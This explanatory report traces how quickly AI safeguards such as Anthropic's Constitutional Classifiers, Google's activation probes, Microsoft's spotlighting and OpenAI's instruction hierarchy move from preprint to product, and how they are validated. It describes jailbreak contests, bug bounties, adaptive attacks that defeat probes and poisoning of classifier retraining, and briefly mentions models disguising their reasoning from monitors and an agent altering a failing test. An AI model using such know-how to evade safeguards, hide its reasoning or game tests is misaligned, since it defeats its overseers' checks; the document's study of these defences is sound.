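# From preprint to deployed AI safeguard: how fast findings are put to use and how they are checked

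## Preprints, safeguards and kinds of validation

A preprint is a research paper made public before peer review, in which specialists advise a journal or conference on whether to accept it. Researchers in AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing harm, often publish this way first, and some of their methods appear in products within months or even on the day of posting. A safeguard is any measure meant to make a deployed AI system safer, whether a training method, a filter, a monitor or a rule of practice. The lag is the time from the first public posting of a finding to its first documented use in a product. When the lag is short, people may depend on a finding before anyone outside the original team has had time to check it, so it matters which checks exist and what each can establish.

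### Where safety findings first appear

Preprints on AI safeguards are usually posted on arXiv, the world's largest preprint server. Volunteer moderators with advanced degrees in their subject look at each submission before it goes public. They can reject work that is plagiarised, falsified or without original content, but they do not referee submissions or give authors feedback on the science. The computer science section requires review articles and position papers to be accepted by a journal or conference first, but this rule does not apply to papers that present a new filter or training method.

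arXiv's moderators have a growing number of submissions to check. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, counted 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, and attributes the rise partly to AI tools. On October 1, 2026, arXiv began limiting each author to two new submissions a month, but that month's total still reached a record 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). These totals cover every subject on arXiv and don't measure the quality of safety papers, but they make it harder to assume that a paper posted there has been closely checked.

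AI companies also publish on their own research pages, where they alone decide what appears. Outsiders can easily miss this work. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, found no papers from Anthropic in OpenAlex, a large open catalogue of research, and had to collect Anthropic's and OpenAI's papers from the companies' websites. The same companies issue system cards, which report a model's tests and safeguards at release. Other findings start as posts on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, discussion sites where researchers post results and readers comment. Readers can raise a good objection within hours, but they may never do so, since no editor assigns anyone to read a post.

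### The main kinds of safeguard

Training methods change the model itself. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and further training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. A model trained this way may refuse to explain how to build a bomb even without other software to block the request. The ratings are imperfect because people make mistakes and like being agreed with, so some models learn to flatter. Developers also use adversarial training, in which they attack their own model and train it to handle the attacks. They need examples of a failure before they can train against it, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the result as a cat-and-mouse game with people who keep finding new attacks.

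A guardrail is a safeguard added around a model, usually a classifier or toolkit that screens the model's inputs and outputs. An input classifier might score how likely each user message is to request nerve agent instructions, and the system refuses any message that scores above a threshold. An output classifier does the same with the model's draft answer. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers screen both. Such filters can be very effective, but they are expensive when the classifier is itself a large language model. A classifier about as capable as the model it monitors could double the cost of running the service.

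That cost is the main argument for activation probes. As a language model processes a text, it computes a long list of numbers, its activations, for every token (a word or piece of a word). An activation probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers as input instead of the text. In the simplest version, a text of *n* tokens with activations *x*₁ to *x*ₙ gets the score (*w*·*x*₁ + … + *w*·*x*ₙ)/*n*, where *w* is a list of weights fitted to examples that people or other models have labelled harmful or harmless. If the score passes a threshold, the system intervenes. The model has to compute its activations anyway, so the probe adds almost nothing to the cost of running the model.

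The formula also shows one way a probe can fail, since a single harmful sentence in a very long document hardly moves the average. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found that probes trained on short inputs did badly on long ones. The Google DeepMind team designed probes that use the highest score in the text instead of the average. They also tried a cascade, in which the probe decides the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones to a language model. One such pairing made fewer errors than the language model alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost.

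Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives developers something else to monitor. A second model can read this reasoning and raise an alarm if, say, a coding agent writes that it will alter a failing test instead of fixing the program. The written reasoning does not always match how the model arrived at its answer. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), models may also learn to disguise their reasoning when training puts pressure on it, so a developer who trains a model against the monitor can make the monitor less effective.

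System design leaves the model unchanged and limits what it can do. A company might let an AI agent edit copies of its files, with no internet connection, and require an employee to approve any change to the originals. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes this general approach as treating the model as one component of a larger system. The protection does not depend on the model behaving well, but the agent cannot do jobs that need the internet. The employee may also approve changes too readily, because people tend to trust automated systems more than they should.

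Developers usually combine several of these measures so that one may stop what another misses. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) calls this defence-in-depth. It helps most when the layers fail on different inputs, and evidence about each layer separately does not show whether they do.

### Five checks on one invented filter

In an invented example, a small team posts a preprint about a filter designed to stop a chatbot from helping people make poisons. The team tests it on 1,000 harmful requests from public collections and 1,000 harmless ones. It blocks 970 of the harmful requests and 10 of the harmless ones. Its false positive rate (the share of harmless requests that a safeguard wrongly flags or blocks) is 1%. If the chatbot answers every harmful request that gets through, the attack success rate (the share of attempts that get a prohibited result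 from the protected system) is 3%. This is a static test, which uses a fixed set of attacks collected before the team built the safeguard.

**Did outsiders read it?** The team submits the paper to a conference, where three reviewers consider whether the method makes sense, whether the comparison with older filters is fair and whether the conclusions follow. They request one more experiment, then accept the paper. The filter has now passed peer review, but the reviewers have probably not run the code, so the figure of 970 still comes only from the team.

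**Reproduction** means getting the same result again with the authors' code, data and settings. In this case, another group reruns the test and also gets 969. This makes a slip in the calculation or a misreported figure less likely. But if many of the test requests closely resemble the ones the team used to train the filter, the second run has the same flaw.

**Replication** means testing the same claim again with a new implementation, other models or other data. A third group writes its own version from the paper's description, attaches it to a different chatbot and tries requests in Portuguese and requests buried in long documents. Its version blocks 710 of the 1,000 requests. The first figure was correct for the first test set but much too high for chatbots in general.

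Older papers may use these two words the other way round. The ACM, the main professional society for computing, swapped its definitions in 2020 to agree with other sciences, as its *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) explains. Usage still varies. *What is Reproducibility in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Research?* (2024) counts a rewritten experiment as "independent reproducibility", which would be closer to replication under the ACM's current definitions.

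Reimplementing someone else's method from scratch takes a lot of work, but it can change how strong a result looks. *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?* (2024) cites a 2018 reinforcement learning replication in which the random starting point and the scale of the rewards greatly affected the apparent improvement. Activation probes are harder to replicate than text filters because a probe fits one particular model and needs access to its activations. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026), which presents a probe for catching hacking requests, leaves transfer to other deployed systems as an open question. The labels come from a language model judge, so a perfect reproduction would also repeat the judge's mistakes.

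**Does it work against an attacker who knows how it works?** In an adaptive test, the attacker knows the safeguard and adjusts to it. This is usually done through red-teaming, in which people are paid or invited to try to make a system fail so that its weaknesses are found before others exploit them. Not all red-teaming is adaptive, since some testers never learn how the safeguard works. Testers with a full description of the invented filter succeed in 55% of their attempts, compared with 3% earlier, although the filter's code has not changed.

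Designers in cryptography have long assumed that the enemy will learn how a system works, and *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) applies this assumption to defences for machine learning. *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models* (2020) adds that the attacker should be able to adapt to the defence, and that a perfect score against attacks that ignore the defence does not show that it works. Kramár's team, whose findings informed the use of probes in Google's Gemini, reports in the same paper that its techniques did not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. Using the probes was still reasonable, since a monitor that needs little compute can stop people who make no effort to get round it, but it should not be expected to give the same protection against a determined expert.

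Attack success rates also depend on how many tries the attacker gets. Bengio and colleagues report that skilled attackers got past the safeguards of leading models about half the time when they had ten attempts. If the attempts were independent, a 7% success rate on each would produce that result, because 1 − 0.93¹⁰ is about 0.52. Comparing a one-attempt rate with a ten-attempt rate is therefore of little use.

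**Does it work on real traffic?** Before switching the filter on, a company can try shadow deployment, which means running the safeguard on real traffic and recording its decisions without acting on them. Suppose the chatbot receives a million messages a day, of which 100 are requests for help with poisons. Even if the filter performs as well as in the preprint, it flags 97 of those requests and, with its 1% false positive rate, about 10,000 harmless messages. Fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct. Once switched on, the filter would block thousands of harmless messages every day from people such as chemistry students and crime novelists. The first four checks might not have revealed this problem, because it results from how rare harmful requests are.

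Kramár's team partly reproduced live use by testing its probes on past user messages with personal details removed. Only monitoring after release can cover attacks and uses that did not exist at the time of earlier tests. For this reason, the British government's AI Security Institute, in *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, asks developers to plan regular reassessment, alongside evidence from red-teaming, static tests and third parties. Such evidence is still limited. Bengio and colleagues attribute this partly to the pace of development and release, which makes it hard to test safeguards under realistic conditions.

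A safeguard can go through these checks in any order and skip some, and which ones it skips can depend on who does the research. A company may run a filter in shadow deployment for months without ever publishing it, which leaves outsiders with nothing to reproduce. A university group may publish everything but have no traffic to test on.

### Who publishes safety research

Strauss and colleagues examined 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. They classed 1,178 of the papers as research on safety and reliability, 795 of them academic and 383 corporate. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind nevertheless each received far more citations for this research than any of the six universities.

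Very little of the research dealt with AI in use. Only 4% of the company papers on generative AI and 6% of the academic ones addressed areas that Strauss and colleagues consider high-risk, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. They found just four papers on moderation and filtering practices, although filters are among the most common safeguards in products. These figures are rough, because the search for high-risk areas relied on key words in titles and abstracts, the sample covers only some institutions, and papers that appeared only on Meta's website are missing. But the gap is probably not just an artefact of the search, since the companies hold the logs of what users ask and how the systems respond, and outside researchers seldom see them.

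A 2026 count of papers at three leading machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) includes authors from everywhere. A language model classified all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 using their titles and abstracts, and labeled 2,328 (4.2%) as AI safety. These rose from 9 in 2019 to 999 in 2026, before that year's NeurIPS papers were included. The largest group, 657 papers, was on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. Another 199 were on safeguards and 53 on monitoring.

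Google DeepMind had an author on 107 of the safety papers, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51. Together that is at most about a tenth of the total, and most of the recent growth has come from researchers with no tie to the established safety organisations and funders. The count probably understates the companies' part, because it includes only papers that passed peer review at a conference. It leaves out preprints, company reports and forum posts that were never peer reviewed, and a safeguard can go into a product based on one of those.

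## How long findings take to reach deployment

The lag between first posting and first documented use is easy to calculate when both dates are public. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), posted on January 31, 2025, described Anthropic's input and output filters. Anthropic first put them into a product with its model Claude Opus 4 on May 22, 2025, 111 days later.

During those 111 days, outsiders could read the paper and question its claims before any Claude user depended on the method. The lag doesn't equal the time the company spent on testing, because Sharma's team had already measured how often its classifiers refused requests in Claude.ai traffic before posting the paper.

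### Zero, negative and unknown lags

The lag is zero when a company releases a product and the paper behind it on the same day, and negative when the safeguard is already running by the time the paper comes out. Kramár and colleagues posted their work on activation probes in January 2026, after their findings had informed the probes that Google runs in Gemini. That lag is negative by an unknown amount, because it is unclear how long the probes had been running.

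When a company deploys a method before publishing it (a negative lag), users depend on something outsiders have had no chance to examine. The company may still have good reasons to deploy first, since it can fix early faults before describing the method, and attackers get less notice. Posting a paper first does not make everything public either. Sharma's team left some details out of its paper to keep the system secure.

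Training methods can easily reach users before they are published, because outsiders cannot see what went into a model's training. In 2026, Anthropic published an account of changes to its safety training. It had seen the need for this work after Claude 4, its 2025 model family, showed several kinds of bad behaviour in an assessment during training. Any model the company trained in between could have included changes that nobody outside had read about.

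The lag is unknown if a company never discloses that it uses a finding, and can also be unknown if the company describes a safeguard without linking it to a paper. In its announcement about Claude Opus 4, Anthropic wrote that it could respond to new jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) by generating similar ones and training a new classifier on them. Researchers have studied this kind of rapid response, but Anthropic credited no paper in the announcement, so the lag has no clear start date.

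### Choosing the two dates

The lag can vary a great deal depending on which paper it is counted from, because most findings build on older ones. Kramár's team credits the simplest kind of probe to a 2016 paper by Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio, which introduced a general tool. Probes reached Gemini roughly nine years after that paper, but before the team published its own 2026 paper on making them work on the long inputs that a live service receives. The 2026 paper is the better starting point for measuring how long outsiders had to check the evidence for the deployed safeguard.

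Two groups sometimes have the same idea at once, as happened with inoculation prompting. In this training method, developers add an instruction that asks for a bad behaviour, so that the model is less likely to show it when the instruction is absent. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025, *Inoculation Prompting*) came from universities, a non-profit and the British government's AI Security Institute. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025, *Inoculation Prompting*) included Anthropic employees and people in its fellowship programme. Both groups published in October 2025, and Wichers's group credits Tan's with the name. If Anthropic used the method, the time to deployment would be almost the same measured from either paper, but the finding would count as external if traced to Tan's paper and largely internal if traced to Wichers's.

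The end date can be even harder to settle. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024), posted by Microsoft researchers in March 2024, presented a way to mark text from outside sources, such as emails, to help a model treat it as material to read and not as instructions to follow. On March 28 Zarfati, a coauthor, recommended the technique to developers on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, in *Azure AI announces Prompt Shields for Jailbreak and Indirect prompt injection attacks* (2024). At that point developers had to write it into their own prompts.

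Microsoft added spotlighting as a built-in option of Prompt Shields, its filter against such attacks, only in May 2025, as a preview that customers could try before general release. The lag from the March 2024 paper was under a month if advice to customers counts as use, and 14 months if only a built-in feature does. Microsoft traces the feature to that paper, but also advertises that it reports suspicious passages and rates their risk, which the paper's experiments did not test. They measured whether marking the text stopped models from following instructions in it, and whether it made models worse at ordinary language tasks.

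*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (May 2025) describes Google's test of a version of this idea that puts markers at fixed intervals inside an email, rather than between words as in Microsoft's paper. A test does not count as use in a product, so it can't be used to measure the time from publication to deployment.

The lag is also hard to measure for openly released models. *Llama Guard* (2023) presents a classifier from Meta that other companies can download and build into their own systems. Even if such a model is released together with its paper, each company that adopts it takes further time to put it into a product. Companies have no particular reason to announce which classifier a product uses, so most of these lags will never be recorded.

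### Eight cases

Another case has fairly clear dates. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) trained a model to give a developer's instructions priority over a user's, and a user's over text from websites and other tools. They posted the paper in April 2024. OpenAI's July 18 announcement of the small model *GPT‑4o mini* (2024) describes the version for developers as the first model to apply the method.

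| Finding | First posted | First documented use | Lag | Did the authors work for the deployer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation probes (Kramár and colleagues) | January 2026 | Gemini, before the paper | Negative, size unknown | Yes, Google DeepMind |
| Spotlighting as advice (Hines and colleagues) | March 2024 | Guidance for Azure developers, March 28, 2024 | Under 1 month | Yes, Microsoft |
| Instruction hierarchy (Wallace and colleagues) | April 2024 | GPT-4o mini, July 18, 2024 | About 3 months | Yes, OpenAI |
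| Constitutional Classifiers (Sharma and colleagues) | January 31, 2025 | Claude Opus 4, May 22, 2025 | 111 days | Almost all, Anthropic |
| Spotlighting as a built-in feature (Hines and colleagues) | March 2024 | Prompt Shields preview, May 2025 | 14 months | Yes, Microsoft |
| Spotlighting at Google (Hines and colleagues) | March 2024 | Test only, reported May 2025 | None established | No |
| Llama Guard | December 2023 | Differs by adopter | Differs by adopter | Differs by adopter |
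| Retraining on synthetic jailbreaks (Anthropic) | No paper credited | Described with Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Unknown | Unknown |

The four positive lags range from less than a month to 14 months. In all four, the deployer employed all or nearly all of the authors. This probably shortens the wait, because the researchers already have access to the model and know the people who decide what goes into it. Sometimes a researcher is one of those people, as with Eric Wallace, who was first author of the instruction hierarchy paper and one of the leads on GPT-4o mini.

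Google's version of spotlighting, the only case that clearly involves an outside finding, got only as far as a test. Eight hand-picked cases are far too few to show how often companies use outside research, and companies may find it easier to credit their own papers.

Two of the lags end with the launch of a new model, and the launch date depends on much besides the safeguard. Anthropic chose to release Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections, including the classifiers, before it had established that the model needed them. It had expected since its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, that it might need them soon. So the 111 days partly reflect Anthropic's release schedule and safety policy. A training method usually reaches deployment only when a company trains or retrains a model, but a company can publish advice about prompts the day it is written.

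Public research on a method may also fall behind after companies put it into products. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) appeared about two years after the original instruction hierarchy paper. It proposes five levels of priority, based on the design of production systems, and reports that no published training recipe goes beyond three or four. Outsiders who study the published versions may therefore be testing simpler methods than companies use.

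### Findings that nobody adopts

Most of these cases came from starting with products and tracing them back to papers. This creates survivorship bias because it leaves out findings that no company adopted.

Looking only at findings that reached products can make adoption seem faster than it is, because this leaves out the findings no one used. In an invented example, ten research groups each post a preprint on the same day. Over the next 24 months, companies adopt four of the findings, after 0, 3, 4 and 14 months, and leave the other six unused. The mean lag among the four is (0 + 3 + 4 + 14)/4 = 5.25 months, but only 40% of the ten findings reach users within two years.

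Leaving out the six unused findings is wrong, but so is giving them a lag of 24 months, because companies may adopt them later or never. Medical researchers have the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. They use survival analysis, which counts each such case as a wait of *at least* a certain length. The usual method, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, gives the share of findings still unused at time *t* as

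S(*t*) = (1 − *d*₁/*n*₁) × (1 − *d*₂/*n*₂) × …

with one factor for each time up to *t* at which a company adopted something. Here *n* is the number of findings still unused and under observation just before that time, and *d* is the number adopted at it. In the example, the share falls from 1 to 9/10 at month 0. It then falls to 9/10 × 8/9 = 0.8 at month 3, to 0.7 at month 4 and to 0.6 at month 14, where it stays.

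The median lag is the time it takes for half the findings to be adopted. Only four of the ten had been adopted by month 24, so the median is more than 24 months, compared with 3.5 months among those four. Calculating the mean for all ten would require guessing what will happen to the other six. Over the first 24 months, however, the findings went unused for an average of (21 + 6 × 24)/10 = 16.5 months.

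Simple counting would give the same 40% for ten preprints posted on one day. The method becomes useful when some findings are newer than others. Suppose three of the six unused preprints had been public for only 10 months when the study ended. They count as unused up to month 10 and then drop out of the calculation, leaving four findings under observation just before month 14. When a company adopts one of those four at month 14, the share still unused falls from 0.7 to 0.7 × 3/4 = 0.525, so an estimated 47.5% of findings reach a product within 14 months.

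This estimate assumes that the three newer findings are as likely to be adopted as the older ones were at the same age. The assumption fails if companies now adopt research faster, or if they have more papers to consider. A study should also record refutation as a separate outcome, because a finding that other researchers have refuted is no longer a candidate for adoption.

Working back from products also makes recent findings seem to reach deployment faster than they do. A list drawn up in December 2026 can include a preprint from June 2026 only if a company adopted it within six months, while a preprint from 2023 can appear with a lag of three years. The newest entries would have the shortest lags even if adoption had not changed, so a few quick cases from 2025 and 2026 are weak evidence that deployment is speeding up.

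Following preprints forward fixes these problems, but it misses safeguards that companies deploy and never publish.

### Deployment often comes before peer review

The shorter lags in the table are less than the usual wait between posting a paper and presenting it at a conference. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues reported attacks that defeat a range of published defences for language models. They posted the paper in October 2025, about ten months before it appeared at USENIX Security, a major computer security conference, in August 2026.

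Kramár's team cited the preprint in a published argument for a deployed safeguard in January 2026, about seven months before its authors presented it at the conference. The team used it as evidence that training a model to refuse harmful requests is not robust enough, and gave this as a reason to add monitors such as probes.

If the papers on the instruction hierarchy and Constitutional Classifiers had each been presented at a conference ten months after posting, both methods would already have been in products for more than six months. On the same schedule, built-in spotlighting would have come after the conference, because it was released 14 months after its paper was posted.

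The ten-month interval comes from one paper, and it overstates how long review takes. It includes the time between the reviewers' decision and the conference, and such intervals can also include a wait for the next submission deadline. Even so, a company that adopts a finding within three or four months often does so before any reviewer has accepted it.

Whether early use is a problem depends on what the company would do otherwise. If a chatbot has no filter, adding one based on thin evidence may do some good, provided it does not block too many harmless requests, whereas waiting ten months would leave users without one. The case for early use is weaker when the new safeguard replaces one that has been tested for longer. It is weaker still when a company relies on the safeguard to justify releasing a more capable model, because an error in the paper could then create more risk than waiting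 would have.

### No systematic study of the lag

Nobody appears to have published a systematic study of how long AI safety findings take to reach products. The nearest research includes *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), which reviews 161 studies that used methods such as interviews, surveys and workshops to study people who build AI systems at companies. Such studies can help explain why a team ignores a tool that researchers recommend, but they are not designed to show when a particular finding was first used.

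The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives some adoption times for AI products in general. Software developers widely adopted coding assistants within one to four years of release. Medical AI that matches human accuracy in research often needs another three to five years for regulatory approval, integration into clinical work and training doctors. These times are much longer than most of the lags in the table, but they measure widespread use across many organisations, while the table records the first use by one. A company that adds a safeguard to its own model can also reach all of that model's users at once, without persuading other organisations to adopt it.

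A 2026 forum study covered an earlier step, from a new AI capability to the safety research that follows from it. According to its author, safety results should cluster soon after the most advanced models appear if safety research depends on those models, and the lags should be long and variable if it doesn't. The author used a language model to score 477 papers and posts from 2019 to 2025 on how far their main result depended on advanced models, but did not measure the lags.

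Only 2.7% of the papers needed a model at the frontier of what was then possible, and 64.4% used weaker models or none at all. This suggests that researchers could have produced many of the results well after the necessary models became available, or in some cases before. Researchers may also have responded quickly to new technology, since the share of papers for which stronger models were helpful but not essential nearly tripled between 2019–2022 and 2023, when capable chat models had become available. These scores are rough, because the language model that assigned them agreed with the author's own ratings on five of ten papers.

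To measure properly how long findings take to reach products, researchers would have to choose the findings before anyone knew which ones companies had adopted. The 1,178 safety and reliability papers that Strauss and colleagues collected would be a reasonable start. By December 2026 the oldest had been public for almost seven years and the newest for less than two, but survival analysis can account for that difference. Researchers would also need to add forum posts and papers from other institutions.

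Researchers measuring this delay would need the earliest date each finding appeared in any form, since a post on a company's website may come before the preprint. They would also need separate dates for the first test, the first preview and the first general release, so that the result for a case like spotlighting doesn't depend on one person's definition of deployment. Release notes, product documentation and system cards contain many of these dates, but companies revise such pages, so researchers should check archived copies. At least two people should independently judge whether each product uses the finding, and record where the authors worked and whether anyone later refuted the result.

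The sample would have to be large. If one finding in twenty reaches a product, 200 randomly chosen papers would give only about ten adoptions, too few to compare outside research with a company's own. Even with a large sample, public documents would miss undisclosed uses, and when a finding was deployed before it was published, they often would not show how long before. To fill these gaps, companies would have to share deployment dates from their internal records, perhaps in confidence with researchers who publish only the totals.

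## Constitutional Classifiers: one case from paper to product

Anthropic has published enough about Constitutional Classifiers for readers to reconstruct most of what happened in the 111 days between paper and product. After the January 2025 preprint, Anthropic published the results of a public contest in February, two reports in May on why it considered its safeguards sufficient, and a paper on a replacement in January 2026. These documents cover several systems under one name, and a good result for one system is often weak evidence about another.

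### From a list of rules to a filter

The "constitution" is a plain-language list of the kinds of content that the classifiers should allow or block. The constitution for chemical weapons allows explanations of high-school chemistry and lists of common medicines, but prohibits help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals. Including allowed content helps keep the classifiers from blocking harmless questions on the same subject.

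Sharma and colleagues gave the list to a language model without safety training, which wrote requests in every category along with harmful and harmless answers. Other models translated and paraphrased these examples, rewrote some in the style of known jailbreaks and generated new attacks. The team added harmless requests from contractors, then trained two language models on the whole collection, one to check what users write and the other to check Claude's answers. If a new threat appears, the company can edit the list and generate fresh examples instead of collecting them by hand.

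The output classifier has the harder job, because a chatbot shows its answer while still writing it. After each token, the classifier has to estimate whether the complete answer will be harmful. If *z*ₜ is its raw score after token *t*, and σ converts a raw score into a probability, the estimate at that point is

*p*ₜ = max(σ(*z*₁), …, σ(*z*ₜ))

and the system stops the answer once *p*ₜ passes a threshold. Using the maximum matches what happens in a live chat, where a low score later on cannot undo a decision to stop. It also makes training unstable, because the classifier learns only from the highest-scoring token. The team therefore began training with the separate scores σ(*z*ₜ) and moved gradually to the maximum.

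### Two systems in one preprint

The preprint's best-known results come from two different systems. People spent over 3,000 hours attacking one set of classifiers without finding a universal jailbreak. A different set added 0.38 percentage points to refusals and 23.7% to computation.

A universal jailbreak is a prompting method that gets past the safeguards on the great majority of questions in a field. Sharma's team focused on these because making a weapon without expertise would require reliable, detailed answers to many questions.

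Anthropic tested a prototype of the system through a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for finding faults, hosted by the security company HackerOne. It invited 405 of 800 applicants, about 183 of whom actively participated, and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got the system to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Participants received a description of the system's design, so this was an adaptive test. An automated grader compared each answer with those of an unguarded model and passed answers with at least half as much detail.

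None of the 113 reports passed on all ten questions. When the grader required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, the best participant passed on six. The team estimated the total effort at 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417, so "over 3,000" is a cautious figure, near the low end of that range. Even that may be too high, because the estimate relies partly on participants' own accounts of their time.

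One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but the cause was a software fault that let up to 128 tokens through after the output classifier had flagged the response. The team did not count this against the classifiers. That is fair when judging the method, but a malicious user would have gained just as much from the fault as from a failure of the classifiers.

The prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, so Anthropic could not have put it into a product. The 0.38 and 23.7 figures come from a lighter system, for which the team trained smaller classifiers on a constitution about chemical weapons only. The team ran them on 5,000 real conversations, where 0.38 percentage points amounts to 19 extra refusals, an increase that Anthropic's announcement said was not statistically significant. In a test with about 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak attempts, the share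 that succeeded fell from 86% to 4.4%.

So people had failed to break an unusable system, and nobody had yet run a comparable human test on the usable one. Anthropic began to close this gap three days after posting the preprint by inviting the public to attack a system guarding against questions about chemical weapons. The system held for five days. On the sixth and seventh, four participants got answers to all eight test questions, and Anthropic judged one of their methods a universal jailbreak and another borderline.

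The contest was easier than a real attack because participants learned from an automated grader when an answer was good enough, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week. Even so, only four of the 339 people who got past the first question finished, and they needed an average of about 50 hours. But less than two weeks after the preprint appeared, somebody had found a universal jailbreak for a system of the same kind. The first product to use such a system came more than three months later.

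### What Anthropic added before release

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy calls for stronger protections, known as AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), for models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain, make or use such weapons. The company applied them to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution and said it might remove them if further tests showed the model didn't need them.

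The policy requires safeguards that are "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model. In its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), Anthropic interpreted this to mean identifying the most likely paths to harm and putting significant obstacles in them. It acknowledged that stricter interpretations were possible, and it set no numerical target because it saw no sound way to calculate one. Anthropic wrote the standard, interpreted it, and decided that its own evidence was good enough.

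That evidence had to apply to new classifiers, which Anthropic trained for the release. It made them smaller and aimed for fewer false positives than in the system from the public contest, and it warned that both changes might make them easier to get past. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the new classifiers at first dealt only with biological weapons, whereas the contest had been about chemical ones. Neither of the two large human tests therefore tested the system that users got.

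Anthropic partly made up for this with automated tests. On a set of successful attacks left over from the original bounty, the earlier classifiers blocked 93.1% and the new ones 98.3%. This static test shows that the new classifiers were no worse against old attacks, but not how they would do against people looking for new ones.

The pre-launch bug bounty came closer to that. HackerOne's participants attacked the new classifiers on Claude Sonnet 3.7, the previous model. Anthropic reported that this and other red-teaming had found "a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks" and that it had a remedy for each, but it did not publish the number of jailbreaks or the hours spent.

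Eight months later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* by Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), also at Anthropic, gave some figures for an older system that guarded Sonnet 3.7. This was probably the system from the bounty or close to it. Red-teamers sent it 695,000 queries and found 13 serious vulnerabilities. With four of these, they got answers to every test question with at least half the detail of an unguarded model, after an average of 27 hours' work. Some of the attempts may date from after the release, but the figures make "a small number" easier to interpret.

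Anthropic also tested whether one successful jailbreak would help someone plan how to acquire a dangerous virus. It divided 24 people with a scientific education but no experience in biology into three equal groups and gave them up to 16 hours for the task. The group with an unguarded model did significantly better than the group with only the internet. The group with a guarded model and a tool that applied the jailbreak did not do significantly better than the internet group, apparently because the jailbreak made the model's answers much worse. With eight people in each group, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit, and Anthropic warned against applying the result to other jailbreaks.

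Several measures deal with classifier failures. In offline monitoring, slower and more accurate classifiers review past conversations. They can find jailbreaks that the live classifiers missed and help measure false positives, but only after the user has received the answer. Anthropic also kept the bounty open for Claude Opus 4, with rewards of up to $26,000, and hired firms to watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks.

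The company expected, based on judgment rather than measurement, that an effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. That allows for such a jailbreak up to a fifth of the time, so the case for release depended heavily on repairing the classifiers quickly.

### The preprint on quick repairs

The release announcement credited no paper for the repair method, but both of the longer reports from May 2025 cite *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024). That preprint dates from November 2024, so the method took about six months to become part of a product's safeguards.

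Peng and colleagues retrained classifiers on machine-written variations of six known kinds of attack. Given one example of each kind, their best method cut the success rate of further attacks of the same kinds by a factor of more than 240, and of altered versions by a factor of more than 15. Much of the improvement came from the variations. Attacks succeeded 12% of the time on average after retraining on the original examples alone, compared with about 1.3% when the team generated 1,000 variations for each kind.

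The team retrained Meta's Llama Guard 2 and used it to protect models from OpenAI, Meta and Mistral. None of this involved Anthropic's products. The team considered the approach suitable for real use only if the company can notice a jailbreak and respond before people do much harm with it, and if a single bad answer isn't enough to cause a disaster. The preprint leaves open what happens when attackers know how the repair works. According to a later paper, *Rapid Poison*, attackers can corrupt the retraining and make the classifier worse.

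Anthropic tested the preprint's findings again. It took about 16,000 prompts from the red-teaming in the Constitutional Classifiers preprint, sorted them by date, retrained a classifier on variations of the earlier half and tested it on the later half. The attacks' success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%. This replication used a different classifier and attacks by real people, but the same company ran it. Sorting by date made sense because a repair has to work on later attacks. However, the later attacks were aimed at the old classifier, and nobody had a chance to adapt to the new one.

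Training for the repair took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluation took one or two hours, though putting a new classifier into service could take days. The repair also raised the false positive rate on a set of advanced biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%.

Of the two preprints, *Rapid Response* probably mattered more to the argument for release. Anthropic, whose standard requires rapid remediation, called this research "an important part of why we believe rapid remediation is feasible". The preprint and the retest support half of that requirement, that a company can fix a jailbreak it knows about, but they don't show how soon it will find out. That depends on the bounty, the offline monitors and the hired firms. The May reports describe these but don't measure how many jailbreaks they catch or how quickly.

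The Constitutional Classifiers preprint gives good evidence that classifiers of this kind make universal jailbreaks much harder to find. The pre-launch bounty was stronger evidence about the classifiers in Claude Opus 4, but outsiders could see very little of it at the time.

### The January 2026 successor

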